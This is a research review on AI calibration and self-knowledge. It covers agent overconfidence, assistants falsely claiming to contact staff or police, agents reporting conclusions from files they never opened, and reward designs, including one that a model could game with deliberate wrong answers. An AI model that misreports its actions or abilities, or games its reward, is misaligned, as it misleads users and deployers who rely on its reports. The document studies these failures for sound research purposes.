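People increasingly give agents long jobs, and the agents' estimates of success could in principle improve as the work goes on. In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models tried to fix faults in real software on 499 tasks from the SWE-Bench Verified test set. Each model could take up to 70 actions, such as running a command, and after each one the researchers asked it to estimate its chance of eventually succeeding. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) explains that eventual success is a better target for prediction than whether the latest step was correct, because a long task usually has many valid routes and there may be no single correct step.

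Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve, but for most models they didn't. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling successes from failures after finishing than after their first action.

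The Sonnet models' discrimination rose early in the tasks and then fell below where it had started. Their confidence climbed quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, which separated the two groups early on. Given enough steps, however, confidence also rose on the failures. Several Sonnet models did much better when the researchers asked them to reflect on the answer they had submitted. Models that used extended reasoning did no better than the others, and some did worse.

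An employee who asks an agent whether it is on track may get a less useful answer halfway through a big claim file than at the start. Asking for a separate review once the work is finished is probably better, although even those reviews were overconfident.

### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all the models Barkan and colleagues tested, but later models have also been overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set in which a typical solution changes about 100 lines of code across four files. After an agent finished a task, the same model estimated the chance that the solution worked.

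| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The agents were 5.5 times as likely to be confident about a task they had failed as to doubt one they had solved. Their estimates for successes and failures overlapped almost completely, so subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would not have helped anyone find the failures. An adversarial version of the review gave the best calibration for all three models.

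*Blind Spots* (October 2026) compared small models with a frontier model, GLM-5.2, on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Each model estimated its success rate from the task description alone. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, by 22 and 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points. All the models lowered their estimates on the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

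The paper also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on the easier set and the small models scored 0.30–0.40. The small models would have done better by estimating 50% every time, which requires no information and scores 0.25.

An employee whose company bought the cheaper tier with the less capable model may get more mistakes and also less reliable warnings about them. But part of the difference in reliability could be arithmetic. If two models both predict 80% success, the one that succeeds more often has the smaller gap between predicted and actual success, even if it is no better at spotting its failures. That may be why *Blind Spots* found a clear advantage for the stronger model while Barkan and colleagues mostly found no trend with ability.

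All of these tasks were computer work that software can check. Omitting an exclusion from a summary is a different kind of failure, and a model could be better or worse at predicting it.

### Stated confidence and internal signals

Steyvers and colleagues found that a model's internal probabilities held much information about its mistakes that people did not pick up from its explanations. People may have missed the information, or the models may not have put it into words. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested models without human readers in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions and recorded the probability each model assigned to the option it chose. Then they showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

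| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of internal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.60 | 0.70 |

For three of the four models, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as guessing would, while their probabilities did clearly better. So at least some of the information is lost before anyone reads the reply. The models' ratings were also badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.16–0.27. A correction fitted on other questions cut the error to about 0.03 or less but left the AUROC unchanged, as subtracting 17 points did for the five summaries.

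Gemma's internal computations may not contain much more information about which answers are right than its probabilities do. Kumaran and colleagues also trained a simple statistical classifier on Gemma's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. At best, the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the score for the model's probabilities. A more elaborate method might find more, but this result is a reason not to assume that a model contains hidden information about which of its answers are wrong.

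The models acted on these signals. When GPT-4o could decline to answer, it declined 57% of the questions, mostly those on which its probabilities had been low. Its accuracy on the rest was 69%, up from 64% when it had to answer everything, a small gain for giving up more than half of the questions. To test for cause and effect, the researchers added a pattern associated with high or low confidence to Gemma's internal activity. Gemma declined 7% of questions when they added the strongest high-confidence pattern and 67% when they added the strongest low-confidence one.

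Deployers may want to set the confidence threshold themselves, with an instruction such as "answer only if you are more than 70% sure". Kumaran and colleagues tried this with thresholds from 0 to 100%, and models responded very differently. GPT-4o was too cautious. With the threshold set at 46%, it declined about half of the questions on which its measured confidence was 80%. The same instruction had almost no effect on Gemma until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers generated 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best. An insurer that changes vendors but keeps its system prompt could therefore get an assistant that declines far more or far fewer questions, and its staff would not know why.

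Software around the model could also use the probabilities to add a warning, without relying on the model's stated confidence. This is easiest when the answer is a single choice from a list. A 200-word policy summary has a probability for every word, but these don't measure how likely the summary is to have left out an exclusion.

An assistant can report some useful information about a task without estimating anything. If it tried to open a policy amendment and the file was missing, the failure is in the record of its work, and the assistant only needs to mention it in the reply. Otherwise, a claims handler who sees only the finished letter has no reason to suspect that the assistant never opened the amendment.

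### What a model can know about its deployment

A model cannot learn from training whether a particular hotel has connected it to the booking system. It can find this out only from the system prompt or the list of tools the deployer's software gives it. If neither makes this clear, the accurate reply is that the model may not be able to help but the front desk can.

Models have not always predicted their own restrictions well. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked models whether they would answer each of about 1,000 requests, some harmless and some that developers forbid, and then made the requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted its own behaviour correctly 32% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, though part of the gap may arise because replies in the wrong format counted as errors. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting a refusal and then answering.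 Those models are out of date, but if the pattern persists, an employee would do better to make a request than to ask first whether the assistant can handle it.

General self-descriptions deserve similar caution. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of character traits. The researchers warn against reading the ratings as neutral measurements, because the same training shapes both the ratings and the models' behaviour.

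### Assistants that claim to call the police

*Protective Capacity Hallucination* (Lee, 2026) examines what happens when a deployer gives an assistant a role but no account of its limits. Lee uses the title term for cases where a model in a protective role claims that it is taking, or can take, a real-world action that it cannot take. The system prompts cast models as the assistant for a water park, a bar, a restaurant, a park or a library, among other settings. The models had no tools and no way to contact anyone, but the instructions did not state this.

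Each scene had one version in which a single person described what had happened and asked for help, and another in which the people involved argued in front of the assistant. In June and July 2026, Lee ran 17 such conditions 100 times on each of eight models, for a total of 13,600 sessions. One model, cast as a flight attendant's assistant, told a passenger with a burn, "I'm going to gently fan your arm with my hand".

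The table shows the percentage of sessions with at least one such claim. The last column covers Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models.

| Scene | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 | Grok 4.5 | Four open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water park, fight over a poolside spot, one person | 57 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 0–100 |
| The same, both people | 100 | 100 | 73 | 100 | 37–100 |
| Bar, customer hit with a bottle, one person | 1 | 96 | 0 | 0 | 0–85 |
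| The same, both people | 99 | 100 | 61 | 98 | 100 |
| Restaurant, dispute over a table, one person | 0 | 17 | 0 | 4 | 0–73 |
| The same, both people | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 13–100 |
| Violence between partners, one person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, both people, with a knife | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0–17 |
| The same, both people, less severe | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–40 |

All eight models made more false claims, on average, when several people were talking. The hotel guest and the parent usually talk to their devices alone, so the one-person results matter more for them. Those results vary widely between situations. GPT-5.6 made no false claims in the bar but made them in 95% of water park sessions. A hotel that tested its assistant on one kind of incident would learn little about how it would handle another. Lee used only one wording for each condition, so some of the variation may come from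 the wording rather than the situation.

The rates also depend on Lee's strict rule, which counted any reply in which the model presented itself as able to do something it could not do. Counted replies included "I'll call the police", "I can help contact venue management" and "do you want me to call the staff?", but not replies telling the user to call the staff. Lee does not report how many of the counted replies described help as already on its way and how many only offered it, so a rate of 100% does not mean that the model told every user it was calling the police.

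The rule is still reasonable, because an offer that the assistant cannot carry out is also false. A guest who replies "yes, please" will wait for someone who isn't coming. But it would help to count the two kinds of reply separately, because they carry different risks. After an offer, the guest has another chance to find out that nothing will happen, while someone who believes an ambulance is coming may not call one.

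Lee considers the objection that a model might have learned these phrases from real venue assistants that can alert staff. Lee replies that a claim should match what the assistant can do where it is now. That is the right standard for the user, who needs the help to be real. But much of the blame still belongs to the deployer, who knew that the assistant had no telephone and did not mention it.

### Why the claims were rare between partners

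The low rates in the partner scenes are the most informative result because those scenes were at least as dangerous as the others. One involved a knife and a head injury, while nobody was injured in the restaurant dispute. Lee's summary overstates the finding by putting the rates at floor level in all eight models. Gemini reached 40% in the knife scene, and Gemma reached 40% in the less severe partner scene. All other rates in the partner scenes were 17% or lower.

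Lee's explanation is that developers train models to be helpful everywhere, but cover only a few well-known dangers, such as domestic violence, when teaching them what to do if they cannot act. In those cases, the model has learned to direct the person to a helpline. In other cases, it still tries to help but has learned no such response, so it infers from its role what powers it should have. A human assistant at a water park could call security, so a model in that role replies as if it could too.

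The helpline figures fit this. When one person described violence by a partner, the eight models named a crisis line in 76–100% of sessions. None named one in the water park fight when both people were talking. The fit is not perfect, since Gemini gave a helpline in 61% of the one-person water park sessions and made false claims in all of them.

One other possible explanation is that a venue has staff and security whom an assistant might plausibly alert, while a quarrel between partners may not suggest anyone like that. Lee could not inspect the models' training data and offers the account as an interpretation.

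The suggested remedy, that deployers should state what the assistant cannot do, is also untested here, because no condition included such a statement. An obvious test would be to add "You cannot contact staff or emergency services" to the same system prompts. That would probably make some difference, though it might not be enough for every model. In a scene on an aircraft, a crew member spilled coffee on a passenger and asked the assistant for help. With a person present who could act, Claude and GPT made no false claims and Gemini made them in 8% of sessions, but Grok made them in all 100, describing how it was applying a cold compress. Lee suggests that Grok was treating the scene as role-play.

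Lee observed these claims only in protective roles, so they do not show that a room assistant would invent a delivery of blankets. They are more relevant to the companion device. If the parent said she had fallen and the device replied that it was calling for help, she might wait on the floor instead of trying to reach her phone.

### Misstated abilities in real conversations

Lee's scenes were invented, but *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines real conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to code by hand, so the researchers used a language model to label them. It flagged 83,342 chatbot messages as misrepresenting what the chatbot could do. On average, these made up 36.7% of the chatbot's messages to each person, and all 19 people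 received some.

The true rate is probably much lower. The researchers checked a sample of 20 messages for this label. The language model had flagged 14 of them, and a majority of the human raters agreed with only five of those flags. If the same proportion held throughout, the average would be about 13%, though the sample is too small to give a precise figure. The paper gives the agreement between model and raters on this label as 0.08 in one place and 0.25 in another, both low on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

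The label also covered more than false claims to have called someone. It included claims of physical acts or access to private data, excessive certainty about things nobody could verify, and promises the chatbot could not keep, such as confidentiality. Some examples came from romantic role-play, where it is debatable whether the chatbot was describing its abilities.

The sample can't show how common this is among ordinary users, because the participants had all reported harm and the researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, and the participants had probably chosen their chatbot themselves. The logs are still evidence that false claims about ability occur outside the laboratory and can continue through very long conversations. One person had asked what the chatbot could access and complained that "sometimes you tell me you do, sometimes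 you tell me you don't". A user may be unable to learn a system's limits from what the system says about them, even after thousands of messages.

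## Training a system to describe its limits accurately

Language models tend to overrate their chances of success, and some claim abilities they lack. Developers can try to correct this with more training, often using reinforcement learning. The model produces many replies, a program scores each one, and an update makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The model learns whatever the score rewards, so the result depends heavily on how replies are scored.

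### Why an honest percentage scores best

Suppose the insurer's assistant attaches a probability to each summary, and somebody later checks whether the summary was right. For a single summary, the Brier score that *Blind Spots* used is

loss = (stated probability − outcome)²

with an outcome of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. An assistant that states 90% loses 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p and the assistant states q, its average loss is

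p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The choice of q affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. If the true chance is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an average penalty of 0.24, while stating either 0.9 or 0.3 gives 0.33. The assistant therefore can't reduce its average penalty by understating its confidence.

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating the true chance gives the best average score. Some natural-looking penalties are not proper, such as the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the assistant is right, 0 if it is wrong). An assistant with a 0.6 chance of being right would lose 0.48 on average by stating 0.6 but only 0.40 by stating 1, so training with this penalty would teach it to exaggerate its certainty.

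To use the Brier score, a trainer needs to know only whether each answer was right, not the true chance that it would be. That is easy to establish for a trivia question and much harder for a policy summary.

### Rewarding right answers and accurate confidence together

Developers usually train models to reason by giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" earns no more than a mistake. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to this reward:

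reward = correct − (stated probability − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99, a wrong one at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong one at 20% scores −0.04.

The training reward has to include credit for correct answers as well as for accurate confidence. If it rewarded only accurate confidence, a model could deliberately give a wrong answer, state 0% confidence and lose nothing. Under the combined reward, if an answer has chance p of being right and the model rates it honestly, it scores p² on average. That is 0.36 for a chance of 0.6 and zero for a deliberate mistake, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and rating it honestly. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, does not guarantee this because its penalties have no upper bound. If it were used for the confidence part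 of the reward, the same honest answer would score about −0.07 on average, which is worse than the zero for a deliberate mistake.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The model therefore often had to detect that information was missing, much as the insurer's assistant would have to if it lacked a policy amendment.

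| | Reward for right answers only | Reward with the Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same kind of question | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination, same kind of question | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Right answers, six other question sets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other question sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Discrimination, six other question sets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

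The Brier term made the model's confidence much more informative with almost no loss of accuracy. But the calibration error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21, and an insurer whose policies are very different from the training questions should expect an error closer to 0.21 than to 0.03. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same unfamiliar question.

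Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward that looks different but works out to the same formula. Training with this reward cut the model's calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of its wrong answers given with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

They also trained a model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning when a step seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If the marker doesn't affect the answer, a model with chance p of being right earns 3.5p on average by using it and 7p − 2 by leaving it out, so it scores higher with the marker whenever p is below about 57%. A claims handler about to reject a flood claim might want a warning even when the model is 90% likely to be right, but the trainer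 has already set the cut-off for everyone who uses the model.

Software can react to the marker by looking up the missing fact before the model finishes, in which case the handler may not need a warning. But across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with the marker rose only from 38.0% before training to 58.7% after, so about four in ten still came without it.

A model can also learn to withhold doubtful answers instead of rating them, as in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025). If a right answer scores 1, no answer scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 3 puts the threshold at 75%. Withholding protects a user who cannot check answers, such as the parent alone at night, but it also denies the claims handler doubtful drafts that are quick to verify.

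### Why confidence training sometimes fails

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, registered a plan for an experiment on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, before collecting any evaluation data. The model's stated confidence was near the maximum on 97.7% of trivia questions. Cacioli had it answer each of 2,000 other questions ten times and set a target confidence for each question based on the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Cacioli planned to train the model only on questions whose most common answer was right, so that it would not learn wrong answers.

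The training reduced discrimination from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy by 7.6 percentage points. Under the registered rules, these results meant the project should stop. The filter had removed nearly every example with a low target, so the model had almost no examples from which to learn when to express uncertainty.

Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, which was not in the original plan, and describes the result as exploratory. Discrimination on new questions rose to 0.774, but the model now stated its confidence as either 5% or 95% almost every time. Answers given at 95% confidence were right 77% of the time, and those given at 5% were right 22% of the time. A claims handler could use these ratings to decide which summaries to check, but should not take the percentages literally. Accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than before training.

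A shortage of low-confidence examples also hampers reinforcement learning, according to Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces, so a model that hardly ever states 30% has little chance to learn when 30% would be right.

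Training Qwen3-8B with Damani's reward reduced calibration error but did not improve discrimination. The model's success rate was 39.1% lower on the harder of two maths tests, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues did see discrimination improve, perhaps because they started from a different model.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose training the model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, each right answer gets a target of 80% and each wrong one 30%. They then pick equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns its confidence from all the answers but imitates the reasoning only in the right ones, which addresses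 the concern that led Cacioli to filter the data. The added training improved calibration and discrimination with five reinforcement learning methods, while accuracy stayed about the same.

Some recent models already state useful confidence without such training, at least on trivia. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports discrimination of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, far above the scores of the older models that Kumaran and colleagues tested. Each model made fewer than ten mistakes on 99 questions, so these figures are rough.

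When they reworded the request for a confidence rating without changing its meaning, 4–9% of the same answers crossed an 80% threshold. A hotel that edits one sentence of its system prompt could therefore change which guests get a warning. They also found seven right answers marked wrong in the official answer key. A reward based on that key would have penalized justified confidence, and an insurer's own records of good and bad summaries may contain similar errors.

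### Training a model on its own measured behaviour

A claims handler can't tell from a percentage that flood exclusions are the problem. To explain that, the assistant needs accurate information about patterns in its own behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) uses "self-modelling" for a model's ability to answer questions about its own behaviour, whatever information it draws on. Its benchmark has nine kinds of question, including how likely the model is to answer correctly, how often a certain feature would appear in its output, and whether a change to the prompt would change its answer. The researchers run the model to see what it does, ask it the question separately, and compare its answer with its behaviour.

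Even strong models can fail to predict their own errors in simple cases. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school maths problem whose answer was 623. When researchers inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten. Both models said the insertion would not change their answer when asked.

Raw scores on such questions can be misleading. If a model's answer changes for only 5% of edited prompts, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule based only on how often each outcome occurs. A resulting skill score of zero means the model did no better than the rule.

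They built the training data in a loop:

1. They take a question from one of about 100 public datasets.
2. A second language model proposes an edit meant either to change the target model's answer or to leave it the same.
3. The target model answers both versions several times, and its actual behaviour becomes the label.
4. If the edit did not have the intended effect, the second model revises it or drops it.

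Reinforcement learning then rewards the target model for predicting the label. Average skill rose in Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS models on datasets kept out of training. Training on one kind of question often helped with other kinds, though unevenly. When the researchers instead trained the models to predict behaviour in long simulated conversations, two of the three improved on the main benchmark and Qwen3-8B got worse.

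The improvement may come mostly from learning how language models in general behave, rather than from introspection. A model with special access to its own workings should predict its own behaviour better than another model can predict it. Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage of this kind, and a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did.

The source of an accurate warning hardly matters to a claims handler, but it matters more to the insurer. The insurer could have a separate model write the warnings, and it shouldn't assume that a model has special knowledge of its own workings just because it describes itself fluently. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) raises a related concern, that more faithful self-descriptions could lead users to overestimate how trustworthy a model is.

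Self-descriptions can also go out of date during training. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that training a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour, so the model may describe an earlier version of itself. Zeng and colleagues also mostly used labels from before training. They saw no significant difference when they updated the labels during training, probably because the training changed the model only slightly. A vendor that replaces the whole model makes a much larger change.

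*Strangers to Themselves* suggests that a system could instead look up a record of its own past behaviour. The insurer could keep a record of checked summaries and start a new one when the vendor changes the model, with no retraining. This seems the most practical way to produce a statement like "I often miss exclusions in flood policies", because the model doesn't need to have learned anything about itself, though somebody has to keep checking summaries.

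Zeng and colleagues' benchmark covers controlled text tasks, not deployed systems with tools and memory. Their preliminary attempts to use the self-reports, for example to improve prompts, produced only small benefits that varied with the setting.

### Training against a listener

An accurate statement can still mislead if the reader takes "fairly sure" to mean more than the system's record supports. Two projects from 2024 therefore scored their systems on how a reader responded.

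Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, had one language model, the speaker, write ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model, the listener, estimated how likely it was to accept each answer. The researchers told the listener to ignore what it already knew and deleted the answer itself from the text, so that it had to judge by the wording. They then ranked the possible results:

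| Answer | Listener | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Joint best |
| Wrong | Rejects | Joint best |
| Right | Rejects | Third |
| Wrong | Accepts | Worst |

Training made the speaker more likely to produce replies like the higher-ranked one in each pair. The speaker could learn from anything that swayed the listener, including tone, details, invented memories and phrases like "I'm not sure".

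Five people then judged Mistral-7B's answers to 100 questions, before and after this training. Excluding questions they could answer themselves, they accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one. The number of right answers they accepted hardly changed, from 31 to 30. Appropriate reliance requires this pattern, but a trivia task with five people is weak evidence of what would happen in an insurance office.

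The training also made models withhold more answers. Mistral-7B gave no answer to 0.8% of questions before training and to about 25% afterwards. These omissions were mostly sensible, since the original model had been much less accurate on those questions. On a second set of questions, the judged truthfulness of its answers rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while their informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.90. This caution is partly due to the ranking, which places accepting a wrong answer below rejecting a right one. The model could also be rude when it was confident, as when it gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its justification for a correct date.

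In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to whole paragraphs, which are closer to what the insurer's assistant writes. They first had a model write many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model merged these into one summary that expressed more confidence in claims that appeared more often, and the first model learned to imitate such summaries. In the second stage, the first model wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the true answer.

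The logarithmic score works here, although it would have failed in Damani's formula. A paragraph containing only a deliberate mistake leaves the reader with almost no belief in the true answer, so the model can't raise its score by writing one. The researchers also penalised the model for drifting too far from its starting point, to stop it from exploiting quirks of the simulated reader.

The trained model, Llama 2 7B, gave human readers significantly better calibrated beliefs than versions trained only for factual accuracy, with similar or better accuracy. It also did well with simulated readers on science questions and biographies, which were not in its training. Band and colleagues define calibration relative to a particular reader, so a paragraph that is well calibrated for the IT manager could be badly calibrated for a new claims handler.

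Later work has developed parts of this approach. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) trained a model to turn levels of confidence into ordinary hedging words, such as "likely". This makes replies more natural, but the wording is set in advance rather than learned from a listener. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trained models to describe images and rewarded them for being understood and for using few words. People could follow the shorter messages and responded faster, but rewarding brevity alone failed. A small penalty for each word could similarly discourage an assistant from adding caveats that do not help anyone decide.

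### Telling the model what it can do in this deployment

The hotel has to state in the system prompt whether the assistant may approve late checkouts, and the model has to base its answer on that statement.

Training can teach a system fixed statements about its limits. According to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), stock denials that begin "As an AI language model, I don't have" come from the supervised stage of training and behave like a policy rather than a belief. A model that has learned to deny having live information might repeat the denial even after a hotel has connected it to its booking system.

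A developer could train against this with sets of conversations that are identical except for one line of the deployment description:

| What the description states | Accurate reply to a request for a late checkout |
|---|---|
| The assistant may approve checkouts until noon | "I can approve that until noon. Shall I?" |
| Only the front desk may approve them | "I can't approve that. The front desk can, if you dial 0." |
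| Nothing about checkouts | "I don't know if I can arrange that. Please ask the front desk." |

A memorised sentence could be right in at most one row, so the model would have to use the description to score well. The third row matters because descriptions will always leave things out, and models in Lee's experiments filled such gaps by inventing abilities.

Nobody appears to have tested this whole remedy, from writing the description to training the model to checking what it then tells users. But there is some evidence on models whose only deployment description is a list of their tools.

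The evidence is mixed on whether current models accurately report what they can't do. *AgentAbstain* (2026) removed tools that a task required. Claude Opus 4.7 named the missing tool and offered the user three options, and GPT-5.5 also reported that the tool was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o were supposed to read an application in a university's financial-aid portal, but they used other tools instead and reported their conclusions as if they had read it. So some current models can already base their answers on the tools they actually have, at least in some cases.

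*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that agents often carried on without critical tools and sometimes still produced correct output. Researchers checked 100 of these correct cases by hand, and in 91 the agent had used none of the required tools. The agents may have memorised the answers, since the tasks came from public datasets. Rewarding correct output alone would reinforce this habit, and it would fail when the answer depends on this week's policies, which no model can have memorised.

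A description can also be wrong. If the hotel withdraws the assistant's permission to approve checkouts and forgets to update the prompt, a model trained to trust the prompt will confidently mislead guests. Deployers could reduce this risk by having software generate the description from the live settings, so that withdrawing a permission also changes the text. The description would still miss changes that the settings don't record, such as nobody being at the front desk one night.

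The model also has to report what happened when it used a tool, even if that differs from the tool's description. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) is a benchmark that compares an agent's final report with what the agent observed after a tool failed, checking for claims of success and invented details. For example, an agent should not report "I verified the page" if the browser timed out. The same comparison could be used as a training reward.

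### What a reward for secondhand users would need

The confidence rewards and Zeng's self-modelling reward involve no listener. LACIE and linguistic calibration include one, but that listener lacks only the answer to the question. A secondhand user also doesn't know what the system is connected to, what it may do or where it tends to fail, and may hold false beliefs about all three.

This difference can make it hard to see which wording matters. Suppose only the front desk can approve a late checkout, and that ringing the desk is 1 unit of trouble for a guest while having to leave early is 10. A manager who has read the hotel's guide would ring the desk after any reply, but a guest who has seen only the "Just ask" card would ring only if told to.

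| Assistant's reply | Cost to the manager | Cost to the guest |
|---|---|---|
| "I've passed that on for you." | 1 | 10 |
| "I can't approve that. The front desk can, if you dial 0." | 1 | 1 |

If the simulated listener resembled the manager, both replies would earn the same reward and the model would have no reason to prefer the second. Training would register the difference only with a listener who lacked the purchaser's context. A suitable reward might be

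reward = −(cost of what the listener does next) − (small cost per word)

To calculate this, a trainer would need several things that trivia games leave out. The simulated listener would need a goal, some mistaken beliefs about the system, and no access to the system prompt. Besides accepting or rejecting an answer, it would need other choices, such as opening the policy or calling the desk, each requiring a realistic amount of time and effort. The scoring program would also need accurate information about the deployment, so that a promise to send blankets earned no reward unless somebody received the request.

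A warning is useless to someone with no alternative. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment in which people responded sensibly to the AI's confidence scores but made no better decisions, because they also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence. The system should therefore reply differently to a simulated parent who has nobody to call at night than to a simulated claims handler who has the policy at hand.

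Parts of this training already exist. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) estimates how likely a particular receiver is to misunderstand a task and chooses a message accordingly, but its receivers are other language models. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained an assistant to ask simulated users questions, and what it learned carried over to real people even though the simulation was imperfect. Those people answered fewer questions than expected, possibly because they stopped once they felt they had conveyed enough. The paper suggests giving simulated users private knowledge of what they have not yet communicated. For secondhand users, a trainer could do the reverse and have the program track which facts about the deployment the listener has not yet heard.

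The biggest obstacle is that simulated listeners do not yet behave much like people. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared several open models with published results from 50 people, who saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. Even the closest model was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. For weakly worded answers about college maths, people relied on the AI 14.6% of the time and Phi 3.5 did so 83.3% of the time. Mistral 7B relied too little on strongly worded maths answers, doing so 9.9% of the time compared with 90.1% for people.

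LACIE avoids part of this problem by counting an answer as accepted when the listener's estimate is above that listener's own median, so a listener whose estimates are too high or too low overall can still rank replies usefully. A useful ranking would not be enough for the reward above, which depends on whether a guest picks up the phone. Trainers would first have to find out what real guests believe after reading each kind of reply, and adjust the simulated guests to match.

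## Testing whether the description helps the user

An accurate description of an assistant's limits may not help a claims handler who doesn't notice it or has no time to act on it. A false description can also seem helpful if it makes staff look careful. For example, if the insurer's assistant still warns about flood exclusions after an update has fixed the problem, staff will be checking for a problem that no longer exists. A deployer therefore needs both an accuracy check, which compares the description with what the system does, and a user trial, which measures whether people make better decisions when they have the description.

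People using a system can do much worse than the system does when tested alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Three language models from 2024, working alone, named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than people who used whatever they normally would at home.

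Many people left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations. Even when a model did mention one, people often left it out of their final answer. Newer models may lose less of this information by asking better questions, but a developer can find out only by watching people use them.

### Checking that the description is true

To check accuracy, the deployer lists what the assistant tells users about its abilities and limits, then tests each statement with the model version, system prompt, tools and documents used in the deployment.

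| What the assistant tells users | How to check it | What would show a problem |
|---|---|---|
| "I've passed your request to housekeeping." | Send 50 requests from a guest room and compare them with housekeeping's list | A request is missing from the list |
| "I can't approve a late checkout." | Ask for one in several ways, then look in the booking system | The system shows an approved checkout |
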